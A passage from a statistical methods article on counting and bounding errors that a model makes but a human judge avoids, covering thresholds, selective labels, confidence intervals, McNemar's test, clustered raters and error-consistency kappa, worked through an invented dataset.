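people per case, and never fewer than one. If a label costs nine times as much as a human answer and the two variances are equal, that is three people. If the labels are free, it is one person per case and as many cases as possible.

These formulas assume that every answer is independent, but a study usually has a few people judging many cases each, so each person's habits affect many answers. A thousand answers from one radiologist show precisely how that radiologist performs, but very little about how others would. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy on one dataset rose from 500 to 2,500.

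Strictness varies between people too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed reviewers' scores for recorded interviews conducted by an AI agent, and found that the reviewer's identity predicted the score far better than the date of the interview did. Reviewers differed mostly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether an event such as a frozen video had occurred. The paper recommends giving a share of every batch to two reviewers, so that a change of staff doesn't look like a change in the agent. A study of model-only errors needs the same overlap if different people judge different parts of the sample.

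### Choosing the threshold before looking

A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the one with the fewest model-only errors will make the model look better than it is, because the low count is partly due to chance. Alves and colleagues avoided this with their fraud model. They trained it on three months of bank account applications and used the fourth month to find the threshold that would flag 5% of legitimate applications. That threshold was 0.051, far below the conventional 0.5. They then applied it to later months.

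Suppose the counts in the invented set come from a threshold of 0.5. The same scores might give these results at two others:

| Threshold | Model-only false positives | Model-only false negatives | All model-only errors | All the model's errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 70 | 4 | 74 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 12 | 44 | 78 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 30 | 44 | 78 |

Neither total changes between 0.5 and 0.7, but at 0.7 there are 18 fewer model-only false alarms and 18 more model-only misses. No case changes from a false alarm to a miss, because its truth label stays the same. If "yes" means cancer, the two rows describe very different models, so it isn't enough to report that 44 errors were the model's alone.

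If an organisation has chosen a threshold, the study should report its main result at that threshold, along with results at one higher and one lower threshold. If the split changes sharply between neighbouring thresholds, readers should not rely on the exact count. If the organisation has not chosen a threshold, the study should report results over the whole range under consideration.

Thresholds cannot be compared between models as raw scores, because a score of 0.7 may mean quite different things in two models. Edakoth and colleagues therefore set each of their four face recognition algorithms to the same rates of false matches, from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Even then, the rate at which reviewers accepted the false matches differed nearly twofold between algorithms. The reviewers' answers also needed a cut-off, because they were on a seven-point scale. Edakoth and colleagues counted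 "I am not sure" as "different". Counting it as "same" would have turned some errors made only by the algorithms into errors shared with the reviewers.

### When only some decisions reveal the truth

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They use the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. In both settings, outcomes are known only for the cases a human approved, which are not a random sample of all cases.

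Let "yes" in the invented set mean "will default", so that the human refuses a loan after every "yes". The bank's records then contain this much:

| Human | Model | Applicants | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|
| approves | approves | 722 | 18 default, 704 repay |
| approves | refuses | 54 | 22 default, 32 repay |
| refuses | approves | 60 | unknown |
| refuses | refuses | 164 | unknown |

Across all 1,000 applicants, the model made 26 fewer errors than the human. On the 776 loans with a known outcome, however, the model made 50 errors and the human 40, which makes the human appear to be the better judge. The records have no outcomes for applicants the human refused, so they cannot be used to identify good borrowers among them. They include all 32 of the model-only false positives but none of the 12 model-only misses, which are among the 60 applicants whom only the human refused.

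The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton concludes that nobody can evaluate such a refusal as right or wrong. That is true of any single refusal, but the totals still have limits. Anywhere from none to all of the 60 would have defaulted, so the model made between 32 and 92 errors of its own. In total, it made anywhere from 50 fewer errors than the human to 70 more. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues explain in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) why this range isn't wider. The 164 applicants whom both would refuse add the same unknown number of errors to each total, so those errors cancel out. If the bank calculated separate ranges for the model and the human and then subtracted, it would get a useless range, from 214 fewer errors to 234 more.

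D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the width of the range as

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(human refuses, model approves),

where ℓ is the cost of a false positive relative to a miss. With equal costs this is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, or 120 errors per 1,000 applicants, which matches the range from −50 to +70. D'Amour was commenting on the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues, who narrow the range by pooling cases from judges who had seen the AI's advice with cases from judges who hadn't. For the Dane County tool, the limits were narrow enough to show that it would have misclassified more defendants than the judge on two of the three outcomes studied, failure to appear in court and new violent crime.

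Narrower limits require further assumptions or more data. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. It then compares failures to appear among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. The method assumes that each judge sees similar defendants, and it doesn't count people who were detained but would have returned to court.

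A bank could instead assume a limit on how much the refused applicants differ from the approved ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst limit the difference in risk between refused and approved applicants with similar recorded details. In the invented set, 2.5% of the applicants whom both judges approved defaulted. If the default rate among the 60 is between 0 and 25 percentage points higher than that, the model makes between 17 and 47 fewer errors than the human. The model would lose its lead only if at least 25 of the 60, or 42%, defaulted, and a loan officer may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

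The most convenient assumption is that, among applicants with the same recorded details, refusal is unrelated to risk. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that one can then weight the known outcomes to get exact estimates of accuracy and fairness, rather than ranges. But loan officers often refuse people for reasons that aren't on the form. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out another problem, which is that if experts always refuse a certain kind of applicant, there are no outcomes to weight for that kind. Without the assumption, Liu and colleagues can still sometimes show that an existing algorithm could be improved, by constructing another that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

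Where possible, collecting some of the missing outcomes is better than relying on any of these assumptions. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which bounds the risk of extreme losses, ranks unknown outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it. By the same reasoning, the bank could lend to a random few of the 60 applicants whom only the human refused, since lending to any of the other 164 would not help show which judge makes more errors. A court has less freedom to experiment because a wrong release may harm a stranger.

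### Asking about some cases more than others

Human answers are often the most expensive part of a study, and most of them go on cases that everyone gets right. If the truth labels and the model's answers are already available, the researcher can ask people about a larger share of the model's errors than of its correct answers. (The face-matching study discussed later also selected its pairs unevenly.) The raw counts are then misleading, and each case needs a weight. If case i had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, it stands for 1/πᵢ cases, so the estimated number of model-only errors is

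the sum of 1/πᵢ over the model-only errors in the sample.

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works for any cell of the table if the researcher knows the probabilities and none is zero.

In 10,000 cases with the same proportions as the invented set, the model gets 780 wrong and 9,220 right. The researcher asks a person about a random half of the model's errors (390 cases) and a random 5% of its correct answers (461 cases). On average, the person will be right on 220 of the 390 and wrong on 35 of the 461.

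| | In the sample of 851 | Weight | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model-only errors | 220 | 2 | 440 |
| Shared errors | 170 | 2 | 340 |
| Human-only errors | 35 | 20 | 700 |
| Both right | 426 | 20 | 8,520 |

Without the weights, model-only errors would seem to make up 26% of all cases instead of 4.4%, and the person would seem to be wrong 24% of the time instead of 10.4%. The estimate of human-only errors is fragile, because one more mistake by the person among the 461 cases would add 20 to it. If the researcher had asked the person to judge only the cases the model got wrong, the model-only count would have been fine, but the researcher could not have estimated the human-only errors.

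Weighting can correct for the mix of cases in the sample, but not for the mix's effect on people's answers. The model got almost half of the 851 cases wrong. A person who sees so many deceptive cases may become more suspicious than usual, or may adjust to a base rate that doesn't exist outside the study. Adding more ordinary cases makes the task more realistic but requires more judgements. The researcher can also give a few people an ordinary random sample and check whether they do as well as the other participants on the cases that appear in both samples.

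## Counting the errors and stating how uncertain the counts are

The invented set contains 12 model-only misses and 32 model-only false alarms. Whether these counts are large depends on how many cases could have produced such errors and how much the counts would change if the researcher drew another 1,000 cases.

### Rates and their denominators

| Measure | Invented set | Question it answers |
|---|---:|---|
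| Model-only miss rate | 12/200 = 6% | How many true positives does the model miss and the human find? |
| Model-only false alarm rate | 32/800 = 4% | How many true negatives does the model flag and the human clear? |
| Model-only share of the model's errors | 44/78 = 56% | When the model is wrong, how often is the human right? |

An organisation that may replace its staff with the model needs the miss rate and the false alarm rate, because they give the risk to people with and without the condition. To estimate what share of the positives found by staff the model would miss, it can divide the 12 misses by the 160 positives that the human found, which gives 7.5%.

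The model-only share is useful for planning a human check on the model's work, but it is a bad measure of the model's quality. Suppose a new version makes the same 44 model-only errors and also repeats all 104 of the human's. Its total rises from 78 errors to 148, yet its model-only share falls from 56% to 30%. A version that corrected all 34 shared errors would make only 44 errors, but its share would rise to 100%.

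The pooled rate of model-only errors is 44/1,000, or 4.4%, but it depends on the base rate. If the same miss and false alarm rates held in a clinic where 1% of patients have the condition, there would be 0.6 model-only misses and 39.6 model-only false alarms per 1,000 patients. The pooled rate would fall only slightly, to 4.0%, but misses would drop from 27% to 1.5% of model-only errors. The share of the model's errors that are model-only would rise from 56% to 66%, because false alarms would make up more of its errors and are model-only more often (32 of 48) than misses are (12 of 30).

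Another reason to count misses and false alarms separately is that they usually do different amounts of harm. Medical researchers already separate them when measuring accuracy. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of AI help in reading scans, calculates sensitivity from confirmed cancers only and specificity from confirmed benign lesions only. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) treats sensitivity and specificity as "co-primary endpoints", meaning that both are main results of a study.

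### What the separate error rates allow

Many studies report the model's error rate and the human's, but not how often both get the same case wrong. Those two rates still limit what the model-only error rate can be. Let eM be the model's error rate on a set of cases, eH the human's error rate on the same cases, and s the proportion of cases both get wrong. The model-only error rate is then eM − s.

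The shared rate can't be larger than either judge's own error rate, so the model-only rate is at least eM − eH, or zero if that is negative. At the other extreme, the errors overlap as little as possible. If eM and eH add up to no more than 100%, there need be no overlap and all the model's errors could be its own. If they add up to more, some overlap is unavoidable, and the model-only rate can't exceed 1 − eH, the share of cases that the human gets right. Together,

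max(0, eM − eH) ≤ model-only rate ≤ min(eM, 1 − eH).

On the positives in the invented set, eM is 15% and eH is 20%, so the model-only miss rate is between 0 and 15%, or 0 to 30 missed positives. On the negatives, there are between 0 and 48 model-only false alarms. Only paired data can narrow these ranges.

The limits are tighter when the model is much worse than the human or when both are often wrong. If the model's error rate is 70% and the human's is 60%, for example, the model-only rate must be between 10% and 40%. But the judges people most want to compare tend to be good and about equally accurate, so the limits are usually wide. In the mammography study described earlier, the AI algorithm missed 47 cancers and the radiologists missed 43. From those totals, the number missed by the algorithm alone could be anywhere from 4 to 47, and the paired data showed that it was 21.

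Model-only misses can be estimated by multiplying the model's miss rate by the share of positives the human finds, but this assumes that the human does as well on the positives the model misses as on the others. In the example, the model missed 15% of the 200 positives and the human found 80%, so the estimate is 12%, or 24 model-only misses. The true number is 12, because the human found only 12 of the 30 positives the model missed. Cohen's kappa measures how far the overlap between their errors departs from the assumption of equal performance. The graded definition also multiplies two chances, but it does so for each case before averaging, so it allows for cases that are hard for both.

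### Intervals for small counts

Another sample of 200 positives from the same hospital might have produced 8 or 17 model-only misses. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies.

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of cases. For 12 errors in 200 cases, it runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this interval can be unreliable even in large samples, especially for rare events. If the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because a study that finds exactly one error gets an upper limit of about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% when n is 591 and just below it when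 n is 592.

The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every true rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising. With X errors in n cases, p = X/n and z = 1.96, it is

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)).

For 12 out of 200, the centre is 6.8% and the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The interval is 2.8% to 5.6% for the 32 false alarms out of 800, and 45% to 67% for the 44 model-only errors out of the model's 78. That last interval includes 50%, so the study doesn't show whether most of the model's errors are model-only.

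For more than 40 cases, Brown and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which is simpler and gives nearly the same result. In its 95% version, the researcher adds two errors and two correct answers to the data and then uses the textbook formula. Here that gives 14 errors out of 204 cases and an interval from 3.4% to 10.3%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They also warn about clustered cases, such as several questions on one passage. Two scans of the same patient are also a cluster. If an old scar causes an error on one scan, it will probably cause one on the other, so 200 scans of 100 patients contain less information than scans of 200 patients. The Wilson formula treats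 every scan as independent, so its interval is too narrow. The researcher can use one scan per patient, or a statistical model that accounts for the clusters. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model of this kind gave intervals that contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

### How many cases rare errors require

Suppose that the researcher finds no model-only misses at all. The textbook interval shrinks to a single point, 0%, as if the study had proved that such misses never happen. A sensible upper limit is the rate at which a clean run of n cases would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring:

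1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If there are no model-only misses among 200 positives, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 1.8%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 368 positives with no such misses, and getting it below 0.1% takes 3,688. At a base rate of 20%, finding 368 positives requires judging about 1,840 cases, and at a base rate of 1%, about 36,800. It is therefore worth collecting extra positives, as long as they resemble those the model will be used on.

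A small study may also fail to find errors that exist. If the true model-only miss rate is 0.5%, a study with 200 positives has a 37% chance of finding none.

Once some errors have been found, the precision of a low error rate depends mostly on their number, X. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√X as a proportion of the rate. With 12 errors, the margin is about 57% of the rate in either direction, and with 100 errors it is about 20%. Finding 100 model-only misses takes roughly 1,700 positives if the rate is 6%, and 20,000 if it is 0.5%.

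Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, suggest collecting at least 1,000 judgements from each judge to measure how far two judges' errors overlap. They also suggest making the task hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and below 90%. Choosing the difficulty this way suits researchers comparing how people and models see, but not a hospital that needs to know how often errors occur in its ordinary work.

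### McNemar's test

The model made 78 errors and the human made 104. McNemar's test uses their paired answers to the same cases to check whether chance could easily produce a gap that large between two equally accurate judges. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, includes the test for comparing two classifiers on one dataset.

The researcher begins by setting aside the 886 cases that both judges got right or both got wrong, since these add the same number of errors to each total. That leaves 114 cases on which exactly one judge was wrong: b = 44 model-only errors and c = 70 human-only errors. If the judges are equally accurate in the long run, each of the 114 is as likely to be one kind as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. We would expect 57 of each, give or take a standard deviation of √114/2 = 5.3. The observed 44 is 13 below 57, or 2.43 standard deviations. Squaring this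 gives the usual form of the statistic,

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (44 − 70)²/114 = 5.93.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value for 5.93 is about 0.015, so equally accurate judges would produce a gap at least this large about 1.5% of the time.

The positives alone give (12 − 22)²/34 = 2.94, with a p-value of 0.086, and the negatives alone give (32 − 48)²/80 = 3.20, with a p-value of 0.074. Neither result is significant at the 5% level. The pooled test is significant because both differences favour the model and pooling combines their evidence, but its conclusion applies only to overall accuracy at a base rate of 20%.

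Pooling is more dangerous when the differences point in opposite directions. Raising the model's threshold to 0.7 left it with 44 model-only errors out of 78, so the pooled statistic is still 5.93, but 30 of the 44 are now misses. If the 34 shared errors consist of 26 misses and 8 false alarms, there are 30 model-only misses and 14 human-only ones, which gives a statistic of 5.82 in the human's favour. There are also 14 model-only false alarms and 56 human-only ones, which gives a statistic of 25.2 in the model's favour. The pooled result favours the model, although the model misses 56 of the 200 positives and the human misses 40.

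Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test for small samples in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. The ordinary version, used above, had a false positive rate above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but the rate never exceeded 5.37%. The traditional "exact" version never went over 5%, but it is so conservative that it often misses real differences. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it and against a version with a "continuity correction", which has the same fault.

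They recommend the *mid-p* version, which also stayed within 5% in every scenario and detects real differences almost as well as the ordinary one. For the 34 positives on which the judges disagree, the exact version doubles the probability of 12 or fewer heads in 34 tosses, which gives 0.121. The mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of exactly 12 heads, which gives 0.090.

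Scoring each positive +1 if only the model missed it, −1 if only the human did, and 0 otherwise, then averaging the scores, gives the model's miss rate minus the human's. The difference is −5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10.7 to +0.7. The model might miss far fewer positives than the human or very slightly more, so a p-value of 0.090 doesn't show that they miss equally many.

None of this tests whether model-only errors exist. One confirmed case is enough to prove that they do. Nor does a larger statistic mean that there are more of them, as we can see by keeping the totals at 78 and 104 and changing only the overlap:

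| Overlap | Model-only errors | Human-only errors | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As large as possible | 0 | 26 | 26.0 | below 0.001 |
| As in the invented set | 44 | 70 | 5.93 | 0.015 |
| None | 78 | 104 | 3.71 | 0.054 |

The most significant result comes from the model with no model-only errors, and the only result that isn't significant comes from the model with the most. If a model and a human each made 100 errors that the other avoided, the statistic would be zero, although switching from one to the other would change the outcome for 200 people. The test helps decide whether the model is more accurate, but to show how many new errors it makes, the researcher should report the model-only rates with their intervals.

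### Several human judges

Suppose that ten people, instead of one, each judge all 1,000 cases, and that the researcher wants the average model-only rate across people like them. The data form a table with a row for each case and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if the model was wrong and that person was right, and 0 otherwise. The 10,000 entries are not independent, because a case's difficulty affects its whole row and a person's habits affect their whole column.

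The *bootstrap* is a common way to measure uncertainty when the data don't fit a simple formula. The researcher draws a new dataset from the old one at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. The estimated uncertainty depends on which units the researcher draws. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studied this with film ratings, where each customer rates many films and many customers rate each film. Drawing single ratings badly understated the uncertainty. Owen's alternative is to draw a set of rows and, separately, a set of columns, and keep the entries where they cross.

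For a complete table, the variance of the average is

case variance/number of cases + judge variance/number of judges + remaining variance/number of judgements.

Suppose the average model-only rate is 4.4%, the case variance is 0.020, the judge variance is 0.0004 (so rates typically differ between judges by about 2 percentage points) and the remaining variance is 0.0217. The true standard error is then 0.79 percentage points. Drawing single judgements would give an estimate of 0.21, drawing cases but always keeping the same ten judges would give 0.47, and drawing both would give about 0.79. More cases would not help much, because ten judges leave a standard error of 0.63 even with an unlimited number of cases.

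Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap is exactly right for data of this kind, but found that drawing rows and columns usually overstates the uncertainty slightly. That doesn't hold with very few judges; with three, the method captures only about two thirds of the variance between them.

Whether an analysis accounts for the same person rating many items can decide whether a result counts as significant. Pandita and colleagues used a dataset in which 123 people had all rated the same 350 conversations, and simulated a comparison of two models' accuracy against 5,000 of these ratings. The p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, and 0.045 when they drew each rater together with all of that person's ratings.

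Radiology researchers often use a formula instead of resampling. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* uses the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes software that uses a model of this kind to plan study size. Resampling only the cases is still correct if the ten judges are the only ones who matter, such as the ten radiologists who work at the hospital, but not if the hospital wants to publish the result as a fact about radiologists in general.

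### Breaking the counts down by group

A low overall rate can hide a high one in a small group. Suppose that 40 of the 200 positives in the invented set are people who have had surgery, and that the misses fall like this:

| | No surgery | Surgery |
|---|---:|---:|
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| Model-only misses | 4 | 8 |
| Human-only misses | 21 | 1 |
| Shared misses | 14 | 4 |
| Model's miss rate | 11% | 30% |
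| Human's miss rate | 22% | 12.5% |

The model-only miss rate is 6% overall, but 2.5% among people who haven't had surgery (Wilson interval 1.0% to 6.3%) and 20% among those who have (10.5% to 34.8%). Replacing the human with the model would reduce misses from 35 to 18 in the first group and raise them from 5 to 12 in the second. In the surgery group, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.021 in the human's favour, although across all 200 positives the model missed 30 and the human missed 40.

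*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found a milder version of this pattern across groups of images rather than people. The machines were more accurate on the full test set, but people and machines were strong on different subsets, so neither could fully replace the other.

A group's error rate needs a denominator from the same group. In Jung and colleagues' study, 68% of the cancers that only the radiologists found were in women who had had breast-conserving surgery. That is a share of the cancers that the system alone missed, not a miss rate, and it would be unremarkable if 68% of all the cancers were in such women. The rate for these women is the number of their cancers that only the radiologists found, divided by the total number of their cancers.

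A group's model-only rate may also be high because the human is unusually good there, as some of the face recognition annotators were with certain faces, rather than because the model is unusually bad. In the table above, the human is unusually good and the model is unusually bad. Reporting both judges' total error rates for each group, as the table does, shows whether one or both explanations apply.

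Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results. If they test 20 groups at the 5% level and there are no real differences, they should still expect about one significant result. They can look for other patterns afterwards, but should confirm any they find on new cases.

Each group also needs enough cases of its own. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a small sub-task within a large language model test should not be treated as a large sample just because the whole test is large. If there had been no model-only misses among the 40 positives with surgery, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 8.8%.

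## Measuring whether model and human err on the same cases

In the invented set, the model misses 30 of the 200 positives, and the human also misses 18 of those 30. Some of that overlap could be chance, but if the human missed those 30 at the same 20% rate as positives overall, they would share only 6 misses. On the negatives, they share 16 false alarms, compared with about 4 expected by chance (the human's 8% false alarm rate applied to the model's 48 false alarms).

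Two judges' errors are *independent* if knowing that one judge is wrong about a case doesn't change the chance that the other is. Judges that work differently can still share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for any judge.

### Error consistency

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed measuring the overlap with *error consistency*. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for how far two people agree when they sort the same items. The researcher first replaces each answer with "right" or "wrong". In the invented set, the model and the human are both right on 852 cases and both wrong on 34, so their records match on 886 of the 1,000, or 0.886. Independent judges with the same accuracies would both be right on 0.922 × 0.896 = 0.826 of the cases and both wrong on 0.078 × 0.104 = 0.008, which makes 0.834.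 Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.886 − 0.834)/(1 − 0.834) = 0.31.

A kappa of 0 means that the judges share as many errors as they would if they erred independently, and a negative kappa means that they share fewer. A kappa of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases.

| Cases | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
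|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positives | 0.830 | 0.710 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Negatives | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.886 | 0.834 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

The records match more often on the negatives, but kappa is lower there (0.23, against 0.41 on the positives). Errors are rarer on the negatives, so independent judges would also match more often there. The difference in kappa may be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap (about 0.12 to 0.35 for the negatives and 0.25 to 0.58 for the positives).

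Error consistency is easy to confuse with the ordinary kappa for the answers. In a yes-or-no task, two judges give the same answer exactly when they are both right or both wrong, so the observed agreement is 0.886 for both measures. But the expected agreement on the answers is only 0.656, which gives a kappa of 0.67. Most of that kappa comes from both judges being right most of the time, so a paper that reports a kappa of 0.67 between a model's answers and a doctor's has not shown that they make the same mistakes.

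### What kappa leaves out

If the model had made 70 errors of its own and the human 44, instead of the other way round, kappa would still be 0.31. It measures overlap and doesn't distinguish model-only from human-only errors. The model's and the human's error rates, eM and eH, supply what is missing:

model-only rate = eM(1 − eH) − κ(1 − expected)/2.

The product eM(1 − eH) is the rate of model-only errors expected if the model and human err independently, and the rest of the formula subtracts the errors they share beyond chance. In the invented set, this gives 0.070 − 0.026 = 0.044, or 44 cases. Readers can therefore calculate the number of model-only errors from a study that reports kappa and both accuracies for the same cases.

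Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. The human in the invented set makes 26 more errors than the model, so their records must differ on at least 26 cases, and kappa can't exceed 0.84. Kappa also can't fall below −0.10, because even with no shared errors, the count would be only eight below the number expected by chance.

Larger gaps in accuracy lower the cap on kappa a lot. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compares language models with human annotators at spotting moral values, such as care or loyalty, in texts. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the values and the annotators missed 52.7%. For one model and one annotator with those miss rates, kappa on the positives could not exceed 0.36, even if the annotator also missed everything the model missed.

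Kappa is always zero if one judge is perfect and the other is not. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports that, in a test of screening abstracts for medical reviews, the best language model found every relevant study, while the best human result was 77.5%. Kappa on the relevant studies would be zero, the same as for two error-prone judges whose mistakes were unrelated. Kappa therefore wouldn't show that the model missed no relevant studies, which is the important fact for someone deciding whether to use the model.

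Pooling positives and negatives can also make errors overlap more than chance predicts, even when they don't within either group. Suppose two judges are both reluctant to say "yes", so that each misses half of 200 positives but raises false alarms on only 2% of 800 negatives. If their errors are independent within each group, kappa is zero in each. On all 1,000 cases it is 0.36, because both judges make most of their errors on the positives. Researchers should therefore report kappa, like the error rates, separately for each group.

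### Kappa as a rate of copying

Klein and colleagues give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Imagine a judge who copies another's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the cases and is right or wrong independently on the rest. (In a yes-or-no task, copying the result is the same as copying the answer.) Their first proposition is that if the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of cases copied. Their second covers unequal accuracies, where kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor f. For records of right and wrong,

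f = 2e(1 − e)/(1 − expected),

where e is the error rate of the judge whose results the other copies. If the model in the invented set were copying the human, f would be 1.12 and the copied share 28%. If the human were copying the model, f would be 0.87 and the copied share 36%. Neither has copied anything, of course. The two percentages describe the same 34 shared errors, and they differ because the copier's own accuracy has to make up the difference in a different way.

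The factor is 1 if the judge being copied is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers comparing several networks with people choose images that people get right 50% of the time, so that a network's accuracy doesn't affect its kappa. This makes sense when there are 16 possible answers, since choosing at random would be right only 6% of the time. In a yes-or-no task, people who are right half the time may be guessing, and two people's guesses would agree only by chance. The recommendation also conflicts with their advice to aim for an accuracy of around 75% to improve precision.

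Kappa is hard to estimate precisely. Using the bootstrap, Klein and colleagues found that its 95% interval can be about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases, which is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines reported in earlier research. They then reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people and still found support for its main conclusion, that people's errors matched other people's better than they matched any network's. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second.

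In the invented set, the overall kappa of 0.31 has an interval of about 0.22 to 0.41. Although the set has 1,000 cases, only 34 are shared errors, so the interval is nearly as wide as the one for 400 cases in Klein and colleagues' simulations.

### Decision variable correlation

A yes-or-no answer usually doesn't show how strong the evidence seemed. Signal detection theory, a standard account of perception, assumes that a judge has a continuous *decision variable*, the apparent strength of the evidence for "yes", and answers "yes" when it passes a cut-off. Two radiologists who ranked a set of scans in the same order of suspicion but used different cut-offs would make different numbers of errors, and their kappa would fall even though they see the same things in the scans.

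Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared the decision variables directly in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They used recordings from the visual areas of two macaque monkeys looking at 3,200 images in eight categories, and showed the same images to 43 networks. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the direction in a brain's or network's internal activity that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction served as its decision variable. They measured how strongly these positions correlated between two brains, two networks, or a brain and a network, and corrected for noise in the recordings. Because each comparison involves only two categories, the method suits binary tasks.

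The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a network. More accurate networks resembled the monkeys less. Kappa on the same data was 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between a monkey and a network. Kappa is lower than the correlation between the underlying decision variables. For example, if two normally distributed decision variables correlate at 0.57 and each judge errs on half of the positives, kappa on the positives is (2/π) × arcsin(0.57), or 0.39. It falls further as errors become rarer.

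Qian and colleagues argue that the very low kappas Geirhos and colleagues found between people and networks partly reflect differences in accuracy. When they reanalysed one of the experiments, kappa was low wherever the gap was large. They show that if two accuracies differ by d, then whatever the accuracies are,

κ ≤ (1 − d)²/(1 + d²).

The argument is sound, but only as a partial explanation. One of the kappas in the 2020 paper was 0.068, and this cap alone would force kappa that low only if the two accuracies differed by about 68 percentage points. A smaller gap can still lower kappa, but people and networks may also find different images hard.

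They also explained the very high kappas between networks. The researchers had converted the networks' answers from 1,000 narrow categories to 16 broad ones by averaging probabilities. This biased the networks towards the same few categories, so they had errors in common. A different conversion method lowered these kappas. In a simulation, giving two judges the same bias changed kappa but not the correlation between their decision variables.

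That stability is useful for comparing how judges see, but it makes the correlation a poor substitute for counting errors. Raising a model's threshold can greatly change the number of model-only misses without changing the correlation. People's internal activity is also rarely available. An earlier version of the method estimates the correlation from yes-or-no answers alone, but this requires inferring a continuous quantity from only two possible answers. The evidence from monkeys is also limited, because it comes from only two animals, with 100 neurons recorded in each.

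### Latent correlation and the gain from combining judges

If two judges fail on different cases, combining their answers may avoid errors that either would make alone. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how different the errors have to be. They had 145 people and five networks sort the same 4,800 noisy images into 16 categories, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then fitted a statistical model in which every judge has a hidden score for each possible answer. The correlation between two judges' hidden scores, called the *latent correlation*, was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

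A person paired with a network therefore has an advantage over two people or two networks, but it disappears if one member of the pair is much less accurate. To see how the limit works, let d be a judge's ability to tell the right answer from a wrong one, in units of the noise in the scores. For two people with the same ability dH and a latent correlation of ρHH, the combined ability is

dH × √(2/(1 + ρHH)),

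and the same formula holds for two networks. For a person and a network it is

√((dH² + dM² − 2ρHM dH dM)/(1 − ρHM²)).

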